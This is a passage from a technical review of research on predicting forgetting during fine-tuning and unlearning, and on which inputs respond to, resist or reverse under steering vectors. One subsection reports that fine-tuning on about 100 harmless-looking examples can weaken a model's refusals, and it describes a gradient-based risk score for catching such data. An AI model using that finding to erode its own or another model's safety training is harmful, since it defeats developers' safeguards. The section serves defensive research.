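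In the same study, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's confidence in the right answers partly predicted which tasks it would forget, but not which examples within a task. None of the other measures they tried predicted forgetting for single examples either. This suggests that small margins don't fully explain forgetting, although random labels push different examples in different directions by chance, which may have hidden a modest effect of confidence. Pooling examples from all 21 tasks could still have produced a misleading correlation.

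### Text the base model already found familiar

The largest test on single examples is in an appendix to *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. It uses two public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the instruction-following version on 52 million tokens of chemistry text and measured its loss on 50,000 examples from its instruction training before and after. They compared each example's rise in loss with the base model's loss on that example, which is low for material already familiar after pretraining.

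Average forgetting rose steadily with base-model loss. Among examples on which the instruction-following model had similar losses, familiar examples were still forgotten about four times less than unfamiliar ones, so that model's loss alone does not explain the trend. The trend also held within individual sources of training data, so it is not explained by differences between sources, such as math problems and chat.

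The fourfold difference is between group averages, and the written analysis gives no correlation for single examples. How well familiarity predicts whether a single example is forgotten depends on how widely forgetting varies within each group. Suppose the groups are the same size, and the loss rises by an average of 0.05 for familiar examples and 0.20 for unfamiliar ones. If the standard deviation within each group is 0.1, the correlation between group and forgetting is 0.6, and a random unfamiliar example is forgotten more than a random familiar one 86% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the correlation drops to 0.24 and the share to 64%, compared with 50% by chance.

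A simple explanation for the gap is that the chemistry training partly undid the instruction training. Suppose two examples both have a loss of 1.0 after instruction training, down from 1.2 and 1.8 in the base model. If the chemistry training reversed a quarter of each improvement, their losses would rise by 0.05 and 0.20, again a fourfold difference. On this account, the useful measure is how much the model's loss on an example fell in the last stage of training. Computing it requires the checkpoint from before that stage as well as the finished model.

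The main experiments show that this kind of history can have a causal effect, although they compare whole models rather than individual examples. The researchers mixed varying amounts of music text into the pretraining of models with 135 million weights, trained each model on music until it stopped improving, and then fine-tuned it on chemistry. The models had nearly the same loss on music just before the chemistry stage, but those that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it afterwards. In a second version, every model saw the same total amount of music text, and moving more of it into pretraining made the loss on music worse before the chemistry stage but better after it. Most tests on models with 1 billion weights showed similar benefits, but with one set of instruction data there was no noticeable improvement in the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the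 new one.

The paper explains this with a linear model. Suppose a model multiplies its input x by a matrix θ, and the new task's correct answers are Ax. One step of fine-tuning with learning rate η then changes θ by

−2η(θ − A)Σ,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the new inputs, which describes how they vary in each direction. If the new inputs never vary along a direction v, then Σv = 0 and the step changes nothing along v. Music learned in directions that chemistry text doesn't use is therefore safe. In the paper's two-layer version, only a model that sees music during pretraining forms such separate directions. Otherwise, later music training has to adjust directions shared with other text, and the chemistry data overwrite them.

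This is nearly the opposite of Merullo and colleagues' curvature edit, which removed weight directions that few examples use. An example stored in rarely used directions could be among the first to fail under that ablation but among the last to fail under fine-tuning on unrelated text. The linear model is far simpler than a real network, but it gives a reason to doubt that one fragility score could predict failures under both interventions.

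### Forty-three known facts

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, tested single facts and found no clear sign that knowledge from pretraining protects them. They used the Gene Ontology, a standard list of biological terms with numerical identifiers (mitochondrion is GO:0005739). Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the right identifier for 43 of 800 sampled terms. The researchers then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on half of the 800 term-identifier pairs, including 22 of the 43. At some point during those epochs, the model got 24 of the 43 wrong.

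Several measures might have predicted which facts went wrong. One was latent knowledge, which a term had if the original model gave the right identifier in at least one of 50 random samples. The others were counts of how often the term and its identifier appeared in biomedical papers, and of how many genes or proteins were annotated with the term. The table gives the hazard ratio for each measure, which compares the rates at which facts went wrong. A value of 0.5 means half the rate. For the counts, the ratio is for an increase of one standard deviation.

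| Predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | 0.86 | 0.16–4.65 |
| Term frequency in papers | 1.04 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Identifier frequency in papers | 0.33 | 0.10–1.16 |
| Number of annotations | 0.62 | 0.27–1.42 |
| Included in the fine-tuning data | 0.10 | 0.03–0.32 |

Only inclusion in the fine-tuning data was significant. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) also uses information about the fine-tuning data to forecast forgetting.

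The other results are inconclusive rather than negative. The interval for latent knowledge runs from a sixfold reduction in the rate to a nearly fivefold increase. The best estimate for identifier frequency is a two-thirds reduction, which would be a strong effect if real. With 43 examples, an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time, though it would detect one of 0.5 more than nine times in ten. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi had even less statistical power, because only 24 facts went wrong and they estimated five effects together.

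Latent knowledge was also poorly suited to this test because nearly all of the 43 facts probably had it. A model that gives the right identifier under greedy decoding will usually give it at least once in 50 random samples. A finer measure, such as the share of correct samples, would distinguish the facts better. In a related experiment on 800 disease-related terms, latent knowledge did predict how quickly the model learned. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn the terms that had latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn the rest.

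The study rules out little beyond a very strong effect of term frequency. It doesn't contradict the OLMo-2 result, which is based on more than a thousand times as many examples and on small changes in loss rather than wrong answers.

### Disputed examples and the method of fine-tuning

The same data can affect an example differently depending on how the engineer fine-tunes the model. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the original weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction:

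W + (α/r)BA.

B and A are narrow matrices, α is a constant, and the rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have. Training only B and A takes much less memory than training W.

Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on sentence pairs from SNLI and a similar dataset, MNLI. For about 1,500 pairs from each, 100 people had each chosen one of the three possible answers. If p_c is the share who chose answer c, their disagreement is the entropy

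H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and about 1.10 when the three answers are equally popular. Steele called a pair contested if H was at least 0.7. The table shows how the average loss on contested SNLI pairs changed during fine-tuning, measured against the majority's answer.

| Model | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | +0.17 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
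| BERT | +0.08 | +0.16 | −0.71 |
| DistilBERT | +0.06 | +0.12 | −0.55 |
| DeBERTa v3 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The loss on contested pairs rose under LoRA and fell under full fine-tuning, while the loss on pairs people agreed on fell under both. Two Qwen models also got worse on contested pairs under LoRA, but Steele had no full fine-tuning runs to compare them with. A flip study that used only one method could easily miss this difference.

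The fine-tuning data included these pairs, so forgetting earlier material doesn't explain the rise. The model moved away from the majority's answer even while training on it. It may have moved toward an answer that many annotators preferred, which a user might not consider damage.

Steele attributes the rise to LoRA's low rank, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. If low rank were the cause, a higher rank should reduce the rise, yet the rise was larger at rank 16 than at rank 4 in three of the four models. Steele also used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning, although LoRA usually needs a higher one. RoBERTa reached 54% to 60% accuracy on held-out pairs with rank-4 LoRA, compared with 67% to 69% with full fine-tuning. The LoRA models may have learned the general patterns but not yet memorized the majority's answer to each contested pair. Repeating the comparison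 at equal accuracy would help separate the two explanations.

Annotator disagreement is an appealing predictor because it is available before any training. Across the 25 settings tested, its correlation with a pair's average loss over the run ranged from 0.06 to 0.43, so it explained at most about 18% of the variation.

Forgetting also depends on how the new examples are weighted. Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues (2025), in *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting*, reduced it by giving more weight to fine-tuning examples on which the pretrained model already had low loss. A record of fine-tuning flips should therefore state the data, method, rank, learning rate and any example weighting.

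### Deliberate unlearning

Unlearning aims to make a model forget chosen training examples, such as private or mislabeled data. Engineers usually judge the result by comparing it with a model retrained from scratch without those examples. By this standard, memorized examples are harder to unlearn, which seems to conflict with the finding that removing only a few neurons flips memorized wrong labels.

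Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, compared sets of 3,000 images with the lowest, middle and highest memorization scores in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They scored each unlearning method by

(1 − d_forget) × (1 − d_keep) × (1 − d_test),

where each d is the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model and the retrained one, on the images to forget, the remaining training images and the test images. A perfect match on all three scores 1.

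Suppose the original model classifies every chosen image correctly and the engineer leaves it unchanged. For images with low memorization scores, a retrained model might still get 98% right because it can learn the answer from the rest of the data, so doing nothing scores about 0.98. For highly memorized images, the retrained model might get only 10% right, so doing nothing scores about 0.10. To do well on these images, a method has to change 90% of the answers without disturbing the rest of the model.

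Most methods scored worse on more memorized images. However, several greatly reduced accuracy on the most memorized images, while accuracy on the least memorized ones often stayed very high. So the memorized answers were easier to flip, as in the ablation studies. "Harder to unlearn" means that it was harder to match the retrained model, which requires flipping the right share of answers and leaving the rest unchanged.

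Methods that train the model on new, wrong labels for the chosen images showed the opposite trend. They did better on highly memorized images, which a retrained model would also get wrong, and worse on the least memorized, which it would get right. Much of the training data supports the correct labels for the least memorized images, so it is hard to make the model forget them for long. When one of these methods lowered accuracy on those images, the accuracy recovered as the researchers unlearned other images.

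Zhao and colleagues used these differences to choose a method for each group. On CIFAR-10, they left the least memorized images alone, trained further on the remaining data to remove the middle group, and used wrong labels for the most memorized. This scored 0.965, compared with 0.73 to 0.85 for four methods applied to all the images together. Sorting the images by a measure based on the model's confidence, which takes less compute, improved the individual methods by similar amounts. This is a practical use of a training measure to predict how groups of inputs will respond to a weight change, but it does not forecast single answers.

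Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) found similar evidence in a language model. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, they trained a T5 model with 220 million weights to translate between English and German, then made it unlearn chosen sentence pairs by training it to raise its loss on them. They measured memorization as the difference between the log-probability the model gave a pair and the log-probability from a model that had never seen it. Unlearning more memorized or more difficult pairs did more damage to translation overall. Text unlike the rest of the training data took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning it barely affected translation quality.

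When the model unlearned the chosen pairs, it also unlearned similar pairs from its training data, while similar pairs outside the training data hardly changed. The same fine-tuning can thus affect two nearly identical inputs differently, depending on whether each was in the training data.

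## Forecasting forgetting from the new training data

A model can still get an example right after fine-tuning on one dataset but get it wrong after fine-tuning on another. A score that describes only the example cannot account for this. Some researchers therefore study whether the new data push the weights in a direction that makes the model worse on that example.

### One update, two old examples

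The inner product that TracIn adds up over past training can also forecast the effect of an update that hasn't happened yet. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the loss on an old and a new example, one small step of training on the new example, with learning rate η, gives

change in old loss ≈ −η g_old · g_new.

Suppose a model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.01. Old example A has the gradient (2, 1), old example B has (−2, 1), and the new example has (3, 1). The inner product with the new example's gradient is 6 + 1 = 7 for A, so A's loss falls by 0.07. For B it is −6 + 1 = −5, so B's loss rises by 0.05. If the new example's gradient were (−3, 1) instead, the update would raise A's loss and lower B's. GraNd measures gradient length, which is the same for A and B, so it would give them equal scores. No fixed ranking of A and B by fragility could be right for both updates.

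### Correcting one mistake at a time

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, tried to forecast which individual answers would flip. They trained a language model for up to 100 steps on the right answer to a question it had gotten wrong, then checked which of its earlier correct answers had become wrong. They drew the earlier questions from 36 tasks in the model's training data. A correction typically flipped between 1% and 10% of the earlier correct answers.

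In one example of such a flip, researchers trained FLAN-T5 to answer "Behavior study" instead of "Media Release" to a question about research methods. Afterwards it no longer labeled "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" as duplicates. On the research question, training had lowered the logit of "duplicates" by 3.78 and that of "not" by 3.38, which did no harm there because neither word was a likely answer. About a third of the 0.40 difference carried over to the weight-loss pair, where it changed the lead of "duplicates" over "not" from 0.07 to −0.07. The label flipped because the original lead was small and the change favored "not".

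The simplest forecast ignored the new example and flagged old examples that earlier corrections had often flipped. A second forecast used a trained language model to turn each example into a list of numbers, h, and estimated the probability of a flip as

σ(h_old · h_new + b_old),

where σ converts any number to a probability and b_old reflects how often earlier corrections had flipped the old example. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that really flipped with the share of flips that the forecast flagged. A perfect forecast scores 100.

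| Model | Weights changed | Past frequency only | Similarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | Output layer | 63.0 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| BART0 | All | 55.8 | 66.5 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | Output layer | 60.0 | 67.2 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | LoRA | 43.9 | 47.1 | 48.7 |
| FLAN-T5 Large | All | 48.4 | 50.4 | 51.5 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | Output layer | 63.6 | 64.0 | 65.9 |
| FLAN-T5 3B | LoRA | 41.4 | 41.6 | 43.0 |

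Taking the new example into account always helped, by 11 to 16 points for BART0 and 2 to 8 for FLAN-T5. In tests of BART0 on types of task missing from the forecast's training data, past frequency alone scored 46, similarity alone 35, and the two together about 50. Much of what the forecasts could predict was therefore a stable tendency of the old example to be forgotten. The study measured that tendency from earlier corrections and did not compare it with the example's history in the original training.

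Jin and Ren also used a first-order formula directly to estimate how much each logit change on the new example would change the logits on the old one. The formula scored 59 to 70 when training changed only the output layer, where the gradients can be computed exactly from the model's last activations. With LoRA or full fine-tuning, it left out the gradients of the deeper layers, and the scores fell to between 13 and 43.

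The forecasts still helped reduce forgetting. When the researchers corrected a series of mistakes in BART0, the model lost 9.3% of its earlier correct answers. Replaying random old examples during the corrections reduced this to 5.8%, and replaying the old examples that the combined forecast predicted would be forgotten reduced it to 1.6%.

### A table of tasks and old examples

The same two researchers extended the idea to whole fine-tuning datasets in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured how much each task raised the loss on 141,876 old documents. The results form a table of about 12 million numbers, with a row for each task and a column for each document.

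If every task harmed the same documents in the same proportions, the rise for task i and document j would be

z_ij = α_i β_j,

where α_i is how much the task makes the model forget overall and β_j is how easily the model forgets the document. With α values of 0.01 and 0.03 and β values of 1, 2 and 4, one task would raise the three losses by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, and the other by 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. This is a rank-1 table. Adding further products of the same form lets particular tasks harm particular documents.

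For the OLMo models, the rank-1 version explained more than half of the variation, and rank 3 explained at least 69%. A forecast based only on the example is the rank-1 version with every α equal, so it can't explain more of the variation than rank 1 does. The newer OLMo-2 models had a more complicated pattern than Pythia. Stronger fine-tuning made the pattern simpler. On a smaller set of 19 tasks, raising OLMo-7B's learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ increased the rank-3 share from 75% to 96%. At higher learning rates, which examples the model forgets may depend less on the new data.

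After fine-tuning on a new task, the researchers measured forgetting on 30 old examples and used patterns from earlier tasks to predict it for the rest, much as a shop recommends products from a few ratings. This reduces testing but still requires running at least part of the fine-tuning.

For flips in OLMo-7B-Instruct, filling in the table scored an F1 of 58.2, against 6.4 for guessing. Adding an average for the example to an average for the task scored 55.8. On unfamiliar kinds of task, this simple sum did slightly better than filling in the table, at 43.6 against 42.9. When the researchers predicted the size of the loss increase instead, filling in the table had a typical error 22% lower than the simple sum's for MPT, another language model, but only about 4% lower for OLMo-7B and barely lower for OLMo-1B.

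These results suggest that some examples are fragile under many different updates. Researchers could next use the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2, both in the study, to check whether learning speed or another training measure predicts β.

On the same data, the gradient inner product had a correlation of only 0.06 with actual forgetting in OLMo-1B, and similarity between the texts did no better. The gradients were computed at the start of fine-tuning, so they may have been a poor guide to how the weights changed over 1,000 steps.

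Counting words can do better, at least for ranking whole datasets. Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the vectors that a language model uses to score each possible next token. For activation h, the gradient for token t's vector is

(p_t − 1)h if t is the correct next token, and p_t h otherwise.

The vector for a token that never occurs in the new data gets a small gradient in the same direction at every step, which lowers the token's score. Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales these small but consistent gradients into full-sized steps. In five of six settings, freezing the least-exposed part of these vectors prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting.

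Han and colleagues then measured what share of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new data. For Pythia-410M, the share was 34% when the new data was math, 56% for code and 63% for Korean, and the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively. The order was the same in two other models, but three datasets per model is a small sample. The study compares only datasets, though the same share would be easy to compute for a single old example.

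### Accurate nearby, wrong over a whole run

First-order estimates can predict the effects of small weight changes almost perfectly and still fail to predict forgetting. In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) tracked 64 known facts at a time while fine-tuning models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. At several points in a reference run, they nudged the weights slightly in eight directions and measured how each fact's margin changed. They used these measurements to predict the effects of other small nudges, and at the lowest learning rate the predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.974 to 0.998.

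They also registered five predictions about forgetting in advance, and all five failed. One involved a statistic whose ranking of facts had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with prediction error, but the correlation fell to 0.08 on new facts. The predictions probably failed because the weight changes were too large for the estimates to hold. In the smallest model, flipping a fact took a weight change of about 1.4 in the directions tested, but the researchers had validated the estimates only up to 0.08. Random variation between batches alone moved the weights by about 0.77 in a 40-step run.

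The measurements could still identify facts that were safe. Let a be a fact's smallest margin during the reference run, less a buffer of 0.01, and let R be a limit on the error caused by changes in the fact's responses during the run. When R is smaller than a, the chance that another run, with the new data in a different order, makes the model forget the fact is at most

exp(−(a − R)² / (2(V + c(a − R)/3))).

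V is the estimated variance of the noise that builds up in the margin, and c is the largest effect one step can have. With a = 0.7, R = 0.2, V = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the bound is about 0.1%.

The proof covers a linear approximation of the model, so Su and Zhang tested the bound on real runs. It held in all 112 combinations of model, data, learning rate and seed. Of the facts that had survived the reference run, 31% had R below a, and the model forgot none of them in almost 45,000 checks. A high R predicts forgetting much less reliably, since most facts with R above a also survived. Even when R was at least 16 times a, 37% of facts survived every run.

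These results are for plain gradient descent with LoRA. Under Adam, the responses stopped scaling with the size of the nudge after about ten steps, so the method may not work for most fine-tuning in practice. It also needs a rehearsal of the fine-tuning run and many partial repeats, which together typically take as much compute as 38 complete runs.

### Slope and curvature

A second-order estimate can do better, but it too has a condition. Write g_A and H_A for the gradient and Hessian of an old task A, and g_B and H_B for those of a new task B. After one step on A, the gradient of B has changed to about g_B − ηH_B g_A. Taking the steps in the opposite order changes A's gradient instead. The two orders therefore end at different weights, and the gap is about

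η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two tasks. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) tests whether the bracket's size, measured over the first 20 steps of training on B, predicts how much of A a small image classifier will forget. The method keeps A's gradient and the 20 directions in which A's loss curves most, and needs none of A's data.

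In three setups where the network had learned A well and forgot it slowly, the rank correlations with forgetting were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. A standard penalty based on how far important weights have moved had correlations of 0.33 to 0.58. In a fourth setup, where the network had reached only 78% accuracy, the correlation was −0.12. When forgetting was fast, the weights soon moved so far that the stored summary no longer described A, and the standard penalty did as well or better.

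Kwapong explains the failure with the expansion

rise in A's loss ≈ g_A · δ + ½ δᵀH_A δ,

where δ is the movement of the weights. The first term is the slope and the second the curvature. Once a network has learned A well, the slope is close to zero and curvature does most of the damage, which the bracket can detect. In the half-learned network, A's gradient was still 94% as long as B's, and the slope accounted for 57% of the damage.

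The same expansion helps explain why the simple inner product is a poor guide to overall forgetting. At the end of successful training, the gradients of the old examples roughly cancel, so to first order a new update helps some of them about as much as it harms others. The gradient can still matter for a single example. Kwapong's correlations are across pairs of tasks, so they do not show which examples within a task the network will forget.

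### Forgetting that reverses

All these forecasts predict only whether a model has forgotten something by the end of fine-tuning. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model can lose facts and then recover some of them without seeing them again. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people. For each attribute, such as hometown, group A's answers came from one half of a list and group B's from the other. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of group A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

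The questions about old and new people have much in common, so an update for one fact also moves the model's activations for the others. If α is the shared part of these internal representations, the activation h of every old fact initially moves as

dh/dt = −α × (the average gradient of the new facts' loss with respect to their activations).

The new facts all have answers in B's half, so training on them at first pushes the network's outputs for every old fact toward that half. B's answers then outscore A's on A's facts, while B's facts are largely unharmed. The network also rescales its activations to a fixed size, so a large shift common to all facts shrinks the differences between them. This eventually interferes with learning the new facts too, and training reverses the shift. Small changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

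Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in A's logits from each fact's logits. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B on new facts and tracked its recall of real facts it already knew. When the new facts were about invented people, whose names reveal nothing about the answers, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts kept falling, perhaps because the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction also lowered recall of the new facts.

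Other evidence suggests that models lose a behavior faster than they lose what supports it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that left out half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the sequences they generated. Their ability to interpret those rules in a prompt and use them to predict what came next lasted far longer, often by orders of magnitude.

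Doubling the learning rate η halves the time until the behavior changes but quarters the time until the internal representations change. With Adam, each step moves a weight by about η. After t steps, the weight has moved ηt if the steps all point the same way, but typically only η√t if their directions are random. Reaching a distance D therefore takes D/η steps in the same direction or about (D/η)² random steps. The measured times fit the first formula for the behavior and the second for the internal representations, so random drift seems to cause the slow loss of the representations.

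Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Its written French broke down before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only later. Until they did, a little French text immediately restored its ability to write the language. In two larger models trained to write code, the separation appeared only in some cases.

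Which inputs count as flipped thus depends on when the researcher tests the model. In Palit and colleagues' biographies, a test during the collapse would mostly show whether a fact's answer belongs to the group that the new data favor. A test after the recovery would show that many of the same facts are intact, and a much later one would show the changes particular to each fact. A training measure that predicts the lasting losses could look useless in the first test. Researchers should record flips at several points during fine-tuning, and could check whether a flipped answer returns when they remove the largest direction of the update.

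### New examples that damage safety behavior

For safety, a developer may also want to predict which examples in a new dataset will do the most damage. Earlier studies found that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless-looking examples can severely weaken a model's refusals. Filters for toxic text cannot catch such examples.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score each new example by the direction in which it would move the weights. They first fine-tune one copy of the model on harmful data and another on data that reward safe replies. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a danger direction and a safety direction. For a training example z, they compute the change ΔW_m that one step on z would make to each weight matrix m, and scale it to length 1. The risk score is

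Σ_m (ΔW_m · danger direction_m − ΔW_m · safety direction_m),

with both directions also scaled to length 1. The scaling of ΔW_m matters because examples with short replies otherwise score too high.

Before this scaling, an example's projection onto the danger direction is, to first order, large when the harmful copy has a lower loss on it than the original model. A harmless-looking reply can therefore get a high score if the harmful copy is more likely than the original model to write it. The researchers report that the score measured risk well on three models and two datasets, and that scores from LoRA carried over to full fine-tuning.

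The score is a one-step estimate, and the damage did not grow in proportion to how far the weights moved in the danger direction. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions, the weights at first moved quickly in that direction, but a measure of safe replies fell only from about 5 to 4. The measure then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. We would expect this if most refusals began with wide margins that the early movement used up. The score ranks the new examples by risk but does not identify which refusals will flip.

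## Steering: which inputs respond, resist or move the wrong way

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations on every input, but the model's behaviour shifts strongly in the intended direction on some inputs, barely changes on others, and shifts in the opposite direction on still others.

### Building a vector and measuring one response

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used a common method, contrastive activation addition. It starts with questions that have two possible answers, one that shows the behaviour (y₊) and one that does not (y₋). The researcher adds each answer to the question x in turn and records the activation a at the answer's token, in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference:

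v = (1/N) Σ [a(xᵢ, y₊) − a(xᵢ, y₋)].

Both halves of a pair contain the same question, so the subtraction removes much of what is specific to its topic. In these tests the answers were A and B, or Yes and No. The researchers chose at random which letter represented the behaviour, so that v would not simply mean "A rather than B".

To measure the effect on a new question, they compared the logits of the two answers:

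m = logit(y₊) − logit(y₋).

They calculated m at seven steering strengths α, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. Its slope is the steerability, s. These seven strengths average zero and their squares add up to 7, so the formula for the slope reduces to

s = Σ α m(α) / 7.

If m takes the values −2.0, −1.5, −0.8, −0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.3 as the strength rises, the sum is 7.9 and the steerability is about 1.1, so each unit of strength raises the preference for the target answer by about 1.1 logits. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

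An input can be highly steerable and still hard to flip. If the line fits well, the answer flips when the steering strength α reaches −m(0)/s, where s is the steerability. A question with m(0) = −0.2 and a steerability of 0.4 flips at a strength of 0.5. Another with m(0) = −3 and a steerability of 1.5 flips only at a strength of 2, although it is almost four times as steerable.

A first-order approximation shows where differences in slope come from. If ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, then for small α

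m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α ∇m · v,

so the steerability is roughly ∇m · v. The vector v is the same for every input, but ∇m is not. An input is anti-steerable when its gradient points against the vector. This resembles the inner product that forecasts forgetting, but with gradients taken over activations instead of weights.

### Large differences within one behaviour

Earlier studies had mostly reported average effects. Tan and colleagues made the first systematic study of variation between inputs, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For every behaviour, steerability varied widely between inputs and was negative for some. In a dataset about accepting correction, most values lay around a high median. In others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the values formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was below zero. In several datasets, almost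 half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

Part of this variation came from the format of the answers rather than the behaviour. In the dataset about accepting correction, the model was easier to steer toward the target answer when its letter was B. In a dataset about a model's awareness of being a language model, steering was easier when the letter was A. Whether the target answer was Yes or No also mattered. The researchers had already balanced the letters when they built the vectors, so balancing does not solve the problem. A general bias toward A does not explain it either, because that would shift m by the same amount at every steering strength and leave the slope unchanged.

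A made-up example shows how much the answer letter could matter. Suppose the target answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half, with average steerabilities of 1.0 and −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each half. The difference between the two averages accounts for 0.49 of the total variance of 0.74, or 66%. If the values are normally distributed, about 2% of the A questions and 79% of the B questions are anti-steerable. Someone who knew only the letter could identify most of the anti-steerable inputs. Asking each question twice, with the answer letters swapped, and averaging the two steerabilities would remove this effect.

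Letter and Yes-or-No effects explained a large share of the variance in some of the real datasets, but left most of it unexplained in others. Training history could account for some of the unexplained variance. This part of the study is about single inputs.

Tan and colleagues also compared whole datasets and found that those that were easy to steer in Llama tended to be easy to steer in Qwen. Vectors usually still worked when they changed the prompt's instructions, though less well on average. Neither result shows that the same questions resist steering in both models or under both prompts.

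### Behaviours without one clear direction

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines why some of these datasets are harder to steer. It uses Llama-2-7B chat and 36 of the datasets, with 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved about a third of all test inputs the wrong way. Two properties of the examples used to build the vector predicted how well a dataset would respond.

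One is directional agreement, the cosine between v and the activation difference for each example. Suppose a behaviour's activation difference is u on 70% of questions and −u on the other 30%. The average difference is 0.4u, so steering along it pushes the 30% the wrong way. The average cosine is 0.4, compared with 1 if all the differences pointed the same way.

The other measure is separability, which is how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer are when projected onto v, relative to the spread within each group. Datasets with high agreement or good separation had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concludes that one straight direction fits some behaviours poorly, so a vector built by averaging cannot control them reliably.

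These predictions are for datasets. To apply directional agreement to a single new question, a researcher could append each answer to the question, take the difference between the two sets of activations and compute its cosine with v. Questions with a negative cosine would be candidates for moving the wrong way.

The study also gives a reason to test each input with more than one vector. The researchers built vectors from the same questions using seven kinds of prompt, some with added instructions or worked examples. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. Two vectors nearly at right angles could therefore have the same average effect while moving different inputs the wrong way. Drawing new examples for the same prompt format would not adequately test this, because with 200 to 500 examples the new vector was almost identical to the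 old one, with a cosine above 0.99.

### What the output layer can read

Billa studied prompts with one-word answers, such as "Paris is the capital of". A model normally applies its output layer to the last layer's activation. The logit lens applies it to an earlier layer's activation instead, which gives the token the model would produce if it stopped there. A concept's linear accessibility at a layer is the share of its prompts for which that token is correct.

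To build a vector, Billa subtracted the average activation on prompts with other answers from the average on prompts with the target answer. Billa then added it to the prompts with other answers and measured how much the target's probability rose. If C stands for the output layer, which is roughly linear, then

C(h + v) ≈ C(h) + C(v).

Steering should therefore work when C(v) gives the target token a high score. In Gemma-2-2B, the vector for continents ranked its target third among about 256,000 tokens, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.20. The vector for odd and even numbers ranked its target below 13,000th and raised its probability by less than 0.01.

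The high correlations between accessibility and steering success are measured across concepts, and some of their strength comes from concepts with near-zero accessibility, where steering also has almost no effect. Among concepts with a peak accessibility above 0.1, the rank correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it was 0.84 to 0.93 in three other models. To get the high correlations, Billa also had to give every concept the same prompt templates and two possible answers. Across families that differed in these respects, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

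Steering at a layer can fail even when the concept is present in that layer's activations. A trained classifier separated the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. When Billa steered prompts about London toward Paris, adding the vector at the middle layer changed nothing, but adding it at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A record of inputs that resist steering therefore has to state which layer was steered.

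Billa also measured how much later layers amplify small random nudges. For random directions u of length 1,

sensitivity = average of ‖f(h + δu) − f(h)‖ / δ,

where f computes the logits from the activation and δ is 1% of the activation's length. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, higher sensitivity went with weaker steering, with rank correlations of −0.73 to −0.99 for five kinds of prompt. Much of this may reflect depth, since early layers are both more sensitive and less accessible. But it is a warning against treating an input that random noise flips easily as one that a steering vector will flip easily.

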